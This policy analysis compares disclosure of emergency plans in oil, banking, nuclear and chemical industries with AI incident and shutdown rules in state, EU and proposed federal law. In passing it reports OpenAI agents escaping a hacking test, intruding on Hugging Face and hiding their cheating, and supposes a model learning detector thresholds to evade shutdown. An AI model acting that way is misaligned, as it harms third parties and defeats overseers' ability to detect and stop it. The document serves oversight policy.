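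A company therefore has some basis for claiming trade secrecy over the design of its detectors and shutdown tools, though the claim doesn't let it ignore a subpoena. The claim is weaker for anything the company already shares with competitors. It would struggle to explain why Congress can't see a warning that it has sent to its main rivals through the Frontier Model Forum.

Fear of lawsuits is a more understandable reason for secrecy. If a plan allows 30 minutes for a shutdown and staff took five hours, a plaintiff can use the plan as evidence that the company failed. To avoid this, companies might write vaguer plans, which would make everyone less safe. But a plaintiff can usually demand the plan in discovery, so hiding it from a committee gives limited protection. At most, the risk of liability justifies withholding lawyers' advice.

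Avoiding embarrassment may be a common motive for secrecy, but it is a poor reason for it. *Transparency in Jeopardy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes private prison managers who resisted disclosing how many inmates had escaped and how much medical care the prisons provided. The companies might have lost business by disclosing this information, but the public needed it to judge the prisons.

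Security arguments for secrecy can also protect a company's reputation. In June 2004, the Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of telephone outages secret, fearing that they would give terrorists a "virtual road map." Schneier noted that the phone companies loudly agreed. He argued that public reports had forced those companies to improve their service and had let customers compare them. The department's fear may have been genuine, but the companies would have benefited from secrecy whether or not terrorists used the reports.

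Companies may defend secrecy more respectably by saying that early disclosure would cause panic. Pozen considers a comparable case in which health officials keep quiet about a new virus until they know how dangerous it is. Their silence might prevent needless fear, but it also prevents people from taking precautions, and the officials themselves decide which matters more. A company whose sales depend on public confidence is even less suited to making that choice alone.

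A model could also learn from a published plan how people would try to detect and stop it. That is a reason to be cautious about publishing the plan, but a much weaker reason against letting a committee read it offline.

### The conflict of interest

A White House and a company each have a stake in their own decisions about what to withhold, but the White House is subject to several checks that a company lacks.

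Voters can replace a president's party or elect a Congress that will press the president harder. The public does not elect a company's directors. Shareholders may, but the people harmed by a runaway model may own no shares. Federal agencies also have inspectors general, who investigate from within and report to both Congress and the agency's head. A company may have auditors and a safety team, but they answer to its managers or board.

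This affects employees who find a problem. At the end of October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about safety researchers OpenAI had fired. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight. The letter illustrates the difference, because its signers had to ask the chief executive for these protections.

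Published rules limit what the government may classify and for how long. Pozen argues that such rules make secrecy shallower, because outsiders at least know how officials create and protect secrets. No comparable rules cover a company's private papers. A trade secret can last as long as its owner protects it, and the owner does not have to record why a document is secret.

Finally, officials are supposed to put the public interest first, while a company also has to make money. Curi reported that Hawley told OpenAI "the American people deserve to know the details of what went on." That is a strong political argument, but it does not by itself legally require a company to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as profit. The directors still decide how to balance the two, and an ordinary member of the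 public generally can't sue to make them reconsider.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate. In 2007, Vice President Dick Cheney's office was refusing to comply with oversight rules in Bush's own order on classified information, according to FAS's *Vice President Makes Secrecy Policy a Joke (Literally)*. It had complied in 2001 and 2002 and then stopped. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. DeFazio is not known to have obtained the annexes through any of the government's checks.

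Companies can also reply that markets, courts and outside evaluators provide some of the same oversight. Swire's economic argument partly supports them. He suggests that government agencies have strong incentives to hide too much about their computer security because they face no market test. A bank or hospital that buys an AI service can insist on knowing how the supplier would shut it down, and can choose another supplier if the answer is poor. That pressure is weaker if there are few good suppliers, and Swire expects companies with monopoly power to hide too much as well. It also does little to protect people outside the transaction, such as Hugging Face, which suffered from an internal OpenAI test that no customer had bought.

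Courts can force a company to produce documents it would never volunteer. But Pozen points out that courts react to disputes and can't help people who don't know something is being hidden from them. A lawsuit also usually comes after the harm, whereas a committee might find a fault in the plan before anyone needs it.

Outside evaluators are the closest substitute for an inspector general. METR and Redwood's investigators read records that no member of Congress is known to have seen, and they reported unflattering facts about OpenAI. They reached their conclusions independently, but they relied on the company for access and agreed with it on the dates they would cover. An inspector general can also face obstruction, but does not need the agency's invitation to begin an investigation.

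## How oil, banking, nuclear and chemical companies disclose their emergency plans

Other industries have given many of the same reasons for secrecy, and Congress has already decided how much of some private emergency plans outsiders may read. None of the four industries compared here keeps its plans entirely to itself:

| Industry | Who approves the plan | What the public can read | What a committee of Congress can read |
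|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | A federal regulator | Pipeline plans with redactions | Full plans, which five companies supplied in 2010 |
| Banking | Two regulators, which can reject it | A public section and the regulators' verdict | Probably the confidential section too, on formal demand |
| Nuclear | The licensing regulator | Most of the emergency plan, but not the security plan | Both plans |
| Chemicals | Nobody in advance | Most of the plan, with worst-case data in reading rooms | Probably all of it, on formal demand |

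### The 2010 hearing on oil spill plans

An oil company's spill plan sets out how it would stop a leak, whom it would call, and what equipment it would use to contain and remove the oil. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killing 11 people. BP and four other large companies had each submitted a spill plan when they applied to drill deepwater wells there. The Press Herald reported that the Minerals Management Service, then the federal regulator, had approved all five plans.

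In early June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked all five companies for their plans, and it received them before a hearing on June 15. The accounts contain no mention of a subpoena. The committee's chairman said in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010) that each plan was at least 500 pages long and that the same contractor had written all five. Ed Markey, then a representative, chaired the hearing and said that the plans overlapped by 90 percent, according to the transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2010).

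Four of the plans discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Three listed a phone number for Peter Lutz, a marine scientist who had died in 2005, according to an account posted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. When Markey pointed out that ExxonMobil had filed its plan four years after Lutz's death, the company's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, replied, "Well, it's embarrassing," as quoted in The Washington Spectator's *Two Congressmen, One Chair* (2010).

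The five companies could reasonably use the same text, since a good procedure can work for all of them. But the references to walruses suggest that nobody at the companies or the regulator had read the plans very carefully.

The committee's findings about capacity were more serious. BP claimed in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, far more than was then leaking from the well it could not control. Chevron and Shell claimed more than 200,000 barrels, and ExxonMobil more than 150,000. All five companies relied on the same contractor for equipment and on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant stored in Kiln, Mississippi. If two large spills had happened at once, the companies would have had to compete for these supplies. A committee could not have noticed this problem by reading BP's plan alone. AI companies' plans could have a similar weakness if, for instance, several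 companies depended on the same cloud provider's staff to cut off a model.

ExxonMobil's plan devoted 40 pages to the media, including 13 prewritten press releases, but only nine to removing oil. Joe Barton of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, agreed that a 500-page "cookie-cutter" plan was no answer, though he thought the companies had the expertise and incentive to write better ones. Michael Burgess, another Texas Republican, complained that the hearing would do nothing to stop the leak and asked why federal agencies had not enforced the existing rules. Burgess was right to question the regulator, but the committee had to read the approved plans to see how badly the regulator had failed.

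The committee entered the plans in the hearing record, and no member objected. Its leaders later wrote to the four companies other than BP to ask for more information, according to the Office of Ed Markey's *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010). The accounts of the hearing do not mention anyone misusing a plan as a result.

### Redactions in pipeline spill plans

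On July 25, 2010, an Enbridge pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and released 843,444 gallons of crude oil. According to a later Department of Transportation audit, investigators blamed "limited oversight" by the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) for the approval of a deficient response plan. It was the second spill that year for which a regulator turned out to have approved a poor plan.

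In January 2012 Congress gave the public a right to see pipeline plans, with exceptions. Under section 60138 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the transportation secretary must keep each pipeline's latest plan on file and send a copy to anyone who asks in writing. The secretary may leave out four kinds of content:

- proprietary information
- security-sensitive information
- specific response resources and the plans for deploying them
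- the size and location of the worst-case spill, and how the operator calculated it

These exceptions cover much of the information that made the 2010 hearing useful. The law does not apply to offshore wells, but if an offshore plan had been redacted in the same way, a reader could have found the mention of walruses but missed the 250,000-barrel claim and the shared stock of dispersant.

Section 60138 governs copies for members of the public and does not mention Congress, so it gives officials no clear reason to redact a plan that a committee demands. A separate law covers the security-sensitive passages. According to the copy hosted by CustomsMobile, that law lets officials restrict such information but does not let them withhold it "from a committee of Congress authorized to have the information."

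Under a similar provision of the Freedom of Information Act, the act's exemptions do not authorize withholding anything from Congress. This matters because Congress has exempted several kinds of company security information from the act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information* (2006) describes. The Justice Department reads the provision as protecting the two chambers and their committees, not individual members, so a member writing alone might receive only the public version of a pipeline plan.

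PHMSA has sometimes redacted spill response plans heavily. After ExxonMobil's Pegasus pipeline ruptured in an Arkansas neighborhood in March 2013, the agency blacked out more than 100 pages of the pipeline's 290-page plan, according to InsideClimate News' *Burst Pipeline's Spill Plan Is None of Your Business, Suggests Regulator*. The agency argued that it was a law enforcement body and that the details could affect public safety. It also removed part of the company's name, leaving "xxon," according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Pipeline Safety Agency Says Public Shouldn't Know Spill Response Plans*.

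The public version of South Bow's *Keystone Pipeline System Emergency Response Plan* (2026) shows a better way to withhold information. The company removed employees' names from one section and inserted a note that it had done so for safety and security, but it left in the name of the vice president who approved the plan. Readers can see what kind of information is missing and who is accountable for the plan, while lower-level staff are harder to target. An AI company could likewise withhold the names of the engineers who can switch off a model, note that it had done so and why, and name the executive who approved its plan.

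The Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would make redactions easier to challenge. Under the U.S. Senate's *PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025*, PHMSA would have to cite a specific statute whenever it redacted part of a document, including one sent to Congress. The bill would also have the Transportation Department's inspector general review spill plans for diluted bitumen, a heavy form of crude, and report to Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis of the PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025* (2026). Members could then learn about faults in the plans without reading them, as they did from GAO's audits of agencies' continuity plans. Portuondo's *House Republicans release pipeline safety bill* (2026) reports that the House was considering a separate bill in June.

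### Banks' living wills

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires large banking companies to write resolution plans, commonly called living wills. Each plan must explain how the company could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way, without a government rescue or serious damage to the rest of the financial system.

According to the Federal Register's *Guidance for Resolution Plan Submissions of Domestic Triennial Full Filers* (2023), every plan has a public section that regulators post online and a confidential section for proprietary and supervisory information. The public section usually describes the company's main businesses and its general strategy. The confidential section can include how much cash each subsidiary would need in a crisis. Banks have an unusually good reason to hide such details, because publishing an estimate that a bank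 would run short of cash could start the kind of run the plan is meant to address.

The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review the plans together. In August 2014 the FDIC found all 11 plans it had reviewed from the largest companies "not credible." The Federal Reserve demanded improvements but did not join that finding, and the law allows penalties only if both agencies agree.

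In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected five of eight plans, from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Neither agency rejected Citigroup's. That December the agencies found Wells Fargo's revised plan still inadequate and restricted the bank's expansion until it fixed the problems the following spring.

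The agencies published their 2016 letters to the banks, which described the faults in their plans in some detail. JPMorgan, for example, lacked a suitable way to estimate how much cash its main subsidiaries would need in a crisis and to keep that cash available. The public could learn that a plan was poor, and roughly why, without reading the confidential section. Also in 2016, GAO recommended that the regulators publish the criteria they used to judge the plans, so that outsiders could see what counted as a failure.

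The latest reviews were much more favorable, with the agencies reporting in May 2026 no shortcomings or deficiencies in the plans of the eight largest American banking companies and 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and an FDIC board member, abstained from voting to release the letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026).

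In September the agencies reviewed 15 more plans. They doubted that American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiencies in any of the 15 (Sanneh 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*). Banks may have become better at planning since 2016, or regulators may have become more lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell, because most of the evidence is in the plans' confidential sections.

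A separate FDIC rule covers plans for the insured banks that these companies own, and in June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut it back. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), the proposal would end the public section, the test of whether a plan is credible, and the requirement to plan around a hypothetical failure. It would also raise the threshold below which banks are exempt from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. The largest banks' parent companies would still file Dodd-Frank plans every two years, according to Sullivan & Cromwell.

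Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, has long doubted the value of detailed plans for failures extremely unlikely to happen as described. The FDIC would rather have information it can use in any failure. Banks would have to map their computer systems and list the times of day when they stop processing deposits and loans, so that officials would know when and how to halt the movement of money.

That idea is useful for AI, because an inventory of running models would probably have helped OpenAI more in July 2026 than a long essay about an imagined disaster. Practical lists are also the part of a plan least suitable for publication, which could help explain why the FDIC would drop the public section. Regulators can publish their opinion of a list while keeping the list confidential, but the proposal would remove the credibility test that gives their current opinion its force.

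Congressional committees can ask regulators for the confidential sections of banks' emergency plans. A bank's claim of commercial confidentiality would be no stronger against a committee than an AI company's, though regulators might try to negotiate over details that could cause a bank run if disclosed.

### Nuclear emergency and security plans

Nuclear operators separate public information from secret information more clearly than the other industries do, because they write an emergency plan and a separate security plan. The public emergency plan covers what operators and local officials would do if a reactor were at risk of releasing radiation, and the secret security plan covers how guards would stop an attack.

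After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring nuclear plants to have an adequate emergency plan before they could get a license to operate at full power. FEMA assesses the parts of each plan that state and local governments would carry out. Plans use four levels of emergency, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency," and list the instrument readings or events that trigger each one.

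Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing rules, nuclear plant operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that a plant has crossed an emergency threshold, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. They must hold a full exercise with those authorities every two years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, so some of these requirements may be changing.

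The public can read most of an emergency plan, including what triggers it, though the published version usually omits phone numbers and other personal details. People living near a plant need to know when to shelter or leave, and local officials need to read the plan before they can rehearse it. OpenAI, by contrast, has not published its full severity scale.

A nuclear plant's security plan is "safeguards information," a category that Congress created in 1980. The category includes guards' tactics, alarm systems and the location of equipment that a saboteur would need to destroy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may restrict this information only if disclosure would significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage, and it must restrict no more than necessary. The rules for declaring an emergency and evacuating neighbors during an attack are public, but the number and positions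 of the guards are not.

Safeguards information is not classified, and it often belongs to a private company. Readers must still pass a background check and have a need to know, and unauthorized disclosure can bring penalties. So Congress can protect a dangerous private document by law even when officials could not classify it. Congress has not created a similar category for AI companies' shutdown plans.

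The 1980 law also expressly denies any authority to withhold safeguards information from authorized committees of Congress. Another law requires the NRC to send two committees annual reports, in classified and unclassified versions, on mock attacks that test plants' guards. Members therefore have access to the plans and receive the drill results. The White House offered DeFazio less than this, and the AI companies are not known to have offered Casar as much.

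Public emergency planning can contribute to a nuclear plant's closure. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that it could not safely evacuate people around the Shoreham plant on Long Island and refused to take part in the plant's emergency plan. The state supported the county. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the plant, which had never operated commercially.

The county had power over the Shoreham plant because an evacuation needed its police and roads, and it would have had that power even if the plan had been secret. Shoreham therefore doesn't show that openness gives opponents a veto, though a company might cite it as proof. An AI company can shut down its own model without a county's help, so publishing its shutdown triggers would not give opponents comparable influence.

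### Chemical plants and the reading rooms

Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan covers the plant's accident history, safety measures and emergency response. It also estimates how far a worst-case release would spread and how many people live within that distance. The EPA can inspect a plant and order corrections, but it does not have to approve the plan before the plant operates.

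The first plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA had considered putting them all on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could search a national database for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. Environmental groups replied that residents had a right to know about nearby dangers and that publicity would push companies to reduce them. That August, Congress passed a compromise that exempted the worst-case data from the Freedom of Information Act while officials wrote a permanent rule.

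The rule they issued in 2000 still governs access. Anyone can visit a federal reading room, show identification, sign in, and read paper copies of the worst-case data for up to ten plants a month. Plants that could affect the visitor's own community don't count toward the limit. Visitors may take notes but may not copy or photograph the pages.

The monthly limit addresses the FBI's concern well because it lets neighbors read about a nearby plant but makes it hard for someone choosing a target to collect data on thousands of plants. It would do little to protect AI companies' plans because only a few companies train the most capable models, and someone could read all their plans in one visit. The ban on copying could still be useful, especially because a model cannot search a paper document in a locked room.

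The 1999 law restricts what officials may disclose to the public, but its exemption does not authorize them to refuse Congress. A committee therefore has a strong claim to the complete data, which its staff would need to compare plants across the country.

A plan can be open to inspection and still miss the main danger. In April 2013 a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its owners had told the EPA that the worst case was a release of ammonia gas that would hurt nobody. The explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which the EPA's rule did not require the plan to cover. A committee reviewing a shutdown plan should ask which models and activities the plan leaves out.

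Chemical companies have also misused security labels. After an explosion killed two workers at a Bayer plant in Institute, West Virginia, in 2008, Bayer tried to restrict what investigators could disclose by claiming that documents contained sensitive security information. At a House hearing cited in a U.S. Senate report (2010), William Buckner, who ran the business, admitted that the company had acted partly to avoid a public debate about a highly toxic chemical stored at the plant. The law now forbids officials to use that label to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, much as the order on classified information does.

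The rest of a risk management plan is less restricted but has recently become harder to get. In 2024 the Biden administration required plants to give hazard information to people within six miles who ask for it, and the EPA put a search tool online. In 2025 the Trump administration's EPA announced it would reconsider the requirement and took the tool down.

### Which plan is closest to a shutdown plan

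Of these industries' plans, the nuclear emergency plan is the most similar to an AI company's shutdown plan. It sets the conditions that trigger a response, names which positions make the decisions, and gives those people minutes to act. Reactors also have automatic shutdown systems that insert control rods when an instrument reading passes a set limit. These limits generally appear in public license documents. This suggests that an AI company could publish at least the general conditions for a shutdown and who must order it.

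The comparison with a reactor fails in two important ways. Copies of a model may be running in several data centers, whereas a reactor is a single machine in a known place. A model might also learn a detector's settings and stay just within them to avoid a shutdown, which a reactor cannot do with its temperature limit.

Living wills are closer to AI shutdown plans in one respect, because they deal with the harm that stopping can do. A bank has to plan for the customers and other banks that depend on it, and an AI company would have a similar problem if it suddenly withdrew a model that hospitals used. But closing a bank takes at least a weekend and often years, under the control of a court or the FDIC, while an AI company could switch off one model without closing. Authorities may also ignore the plan. Swiss regulators had one ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but the government arranged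 a takeover by its rival UBS instead.

An oil spill plan is more like the containment part of an incident-response plan, since it begins after something has escaped. But OpenAI's agents looked for new ways out, which oil does not do. Chemical plans are a good example of how to tell people about a danger, but they mostly concern people who live near a known site, while an AI model may put people at risk anywhere.

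The largest difference between these industries and AI is regulation. Oil companies, banks and nuclear operators needed the government's permission to operate, and to get or keep it they had to give officials a plan. By the time a committee asked, the government already had the plan and the power to demand a better one. An AI company does not need a federal license to train a model, and it may not have shown its shutdown plan to any official. It can fairly argue that the nuclear and banking rules do not bind it.

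That argument is weaker against a request like the one in 2010, when the committee asked the companies directly instead of relying on the regulator's files. Oil executives probably had more to lose by refusing, since they needed permits and the country was watching the spill on television. But the committee did not need the Minerals Management Service's authority to ask, and a committee could send the same letter to five AI companies.

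Congress can also require a plan without first creating a licensing system. Chemical plants have to file theirs even though nobody approves them in advance. The fertilizer depot in Texas shows the risk of requiring only a filing, because a company can comply by submitting a plan that leaves out its most dangerous material.

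## Who receives the plans under AI laws and bills

AI laws resemble the rules for chemical plants more than those for nuclear plants. The AI laws make a company publish or file something, but no official has to approve it before the company trains a model. They differ on whether a company must have an incident or shutdown plan, who receives it, what the company may redact and who can check the redactions. None of the laws or bills compared here gives a legislator a right to read a company's full plan.

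### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text. Each company must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten subjects.

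One of the ten is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents," but none is shutting down a model. A company therefore has to describe how it responds to incidents, but it does not necessarily have to publish the plan itself. OpenAI wrote its two-page summary partly to comply with this law.

The company may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted, and keep the original for five years. It does not have to send the original to anyone, so no official routinely compares the two versions. The state attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, could presumably demand the original in a lawsuit. The law also forbids materially false or misleading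 statements about how a company follows its framework, which gives some protection to people who can read only the redacted version.

Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The largest companies also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, normally every three months.

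The public can't obtain these reports under California's public records law. The attorney general or the office may choose to send incident reports to the Legislature, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must give the Legislature an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. These totals could show that incidents are becoming more common, but not whether a company followed its own plan.

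California's lawmakers justified the law partly by writing in its findings that, under voluntary disclosure, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient." The law makes disclosure more consistent, but a two-page summary may not be sufficient.

California could also stop receiving incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services may let companies comply by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require them to send anything to the state. State legislators would then depend on federal officials to learn about incidents at companies based in San Francisco.

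### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law, as first passed in 2025, gave officials more access to developers' plans. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, it required large developers to make unredacted copies of their safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026. It repeals and replaces the earlier article. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the change brought the law closer to California's, which requires neither an audit nor unredacted copies for officials. New York seems to have given up its most direct way of checking redactions.

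Once New York's final law takes effect on January 1, 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also publish safety frameworks and register with the state by that date, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other government bodies, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That wording seems broad enough to include a legislative committee, but the department decides whether to share the reports. The department must also produce an annual report from 2028. In November, Attorney General Letitia James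 announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

A new office within the department can write rules, so it might ask companies for more detail about shutdowns. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It is unclear whether the office could require a kill switch under a law that is mainly about disclosure.

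In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending New York's reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan's main reason is that some of the most serious risks may appear while a company is still using a model internally, when the public has no way to notice them. This would give the reports to more regulators, but would not by itself give them to legislators.

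### The European Union

Europe's regulator is entitled to more information than California's or New York's. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detailed terms. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

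OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The article notes that Europe "never had to ask for the reporting," whereas members of Congress had to write letters, and that the AI Office publishes nothing about the reports it receives. The act requires officials to keep companies' trade secrets confidential and gives members of the European Parliament no special right to read a framework. The code expects companies to publish summaries of their frameworks, with sensitive material removed, when needed to deal with systemic risks. Europe's regulator therefore has more access to the frameworks than its legislators or the public.

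Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. That power might not cover a research prototype. OpenAI says the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was internal and never placed on the market, so it is unsettled whether the company had to report the incident in Europe.

### A kill switch without a written plan

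Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down entirely. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

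It would not require a written plan for who decides to use the switch, on what grounds or how fast. A switch alone would not have led OpenAI's responders to stop the hacking test sooner on July 19, though it might have helped them shut down every copy of the model faster.

The Department of Homeland Security could fill part of this gap, since the bill directs it to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. It could also subpoena a company's plan. If it found that a serious incident had occurred, it could order the company to slow, suspend or shut down the model. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would check by audit or inspection. The penalty for violating the emergency provisions could reach $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other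 violations.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the department. The public could not use federal or state records laws to obtain any nonpublic information the companies submitted.

The bill's supporters have talked mostly about control rather than disclosure. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast," according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Trump administration has objected generally that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to the same account. The bill includes a duty to obey shutdown orders but not the much lighter duty to show an existing plan to a committee.

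### Incidents during testing

Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, but the bill might not have covered it. The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of hacking ability, so the company could say it had nothing to report.

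Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment," which the agents had left. That is a good answer for red-teaming, but the bill does not define "other structured testing." The bill also applies to technology that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved. The timing may explain the exclusion, since the draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

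California's law has a different gap. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category might apply to OpenAI's agents, which tried to hide their cheating. The law exempts deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking.

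Moran had introduced a separate bill on June 25, before the incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require companies to tell the Commerce Department within seven days when a model tries to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. It excludes such behavior only if a test designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behavior did not suggest that the model would act similarly in real use. A company would have difficulty applying that exclusion to a break-in at another firm. The bill also covers near misses, in which only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm. However, the Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers, so unreleased models would be covered only if the department included them.

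A third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would probably have covered the incident too. It would count any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt, and require the company to report it within 72 hours. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but agents hacking a stranger's servers without their developer's knowledge would be a strong example.

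### Who could check a redaction

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the kill switch bill. Its cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that they took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act has the strongest rules among the American laws and bills for checking what companies withhold.

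Like California's law, the bill would require large developers to publish a framework that covers incident response. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which could include triggers, deadlines and named decision-makers. The bill itself lists none of these.

Companies could redact material for much the same reasons as in California, and also to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms." A shutdown plan is arguably such a mechanism, so a company might withhold nearly all of it from the public. But it would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions, so someone outside the company could check whether a redaction hid a password or an embarrassing deadline.

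Two kinds of outside reviewer could also read the originals. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The developer could require the auditor to read the documents on company premises and forbid copying or note-taking, much as the government restricts access to chemical plants' worst-case data.

An auditor of this kind could find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was bad. A separate organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the plan is adequate. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one. It would report at least every six months, to the department and the company at the same time, so that the company could not edit the findings first. It would also have to disclose any material limits on its access,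 such as the agreed dates that confined METR and Redwood's investigation.

The under secretary, the U.S. attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review if they thought a company had redacted too much of one of these reports. The under secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the unredacted report in private. The bill sets out no such procedure for the framework itself, and a committee, a journalist or a member of the public could not start a review.

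The drafting is also inconsistent. One clause gives federal officials only a redacted version of the annual audit, while another seems to entitle the under secretary to the whole report.

### What Congress would receive

The federal bills differ in what Congress would be told. Under the kill switch bill, the Department of Homeland Security would report to Congress after ordering a company to act. The report would name the company and explain what the department ordered and why. The bill sets no deadline for the report, names no committee to receive it and does not require the department to attach the company's incident report. If an incident ended without an order, the department would not have to tell Congress about it.

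The AI Incident Reporting Act would tell Congress about incidents even if the government issued no order. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to inform ten people of any report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm:

- the Speaker and the minority leader of the House
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate
- the chairs of the House committees on science, energy and commerce, and intelligence
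- the chairs of the Senate committees on commerce, energy, and intelligence

This group is larger than the Gang of Eight but more partisan. The minority party has half the seats in the Gang of Eight, but would have only two of these ten when one party controls both chambers, as the Democrats will from January 2027. The department would have to "inform" the ten of a report, but would not have to give them a copy.

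For less urgent cases, the bill allows 30 days but refers only to supplemental reports, which are the updates companies send after their first report. Read literally, the bill would not require the department to tell Congress about a less serious incident if the company never sent an update.

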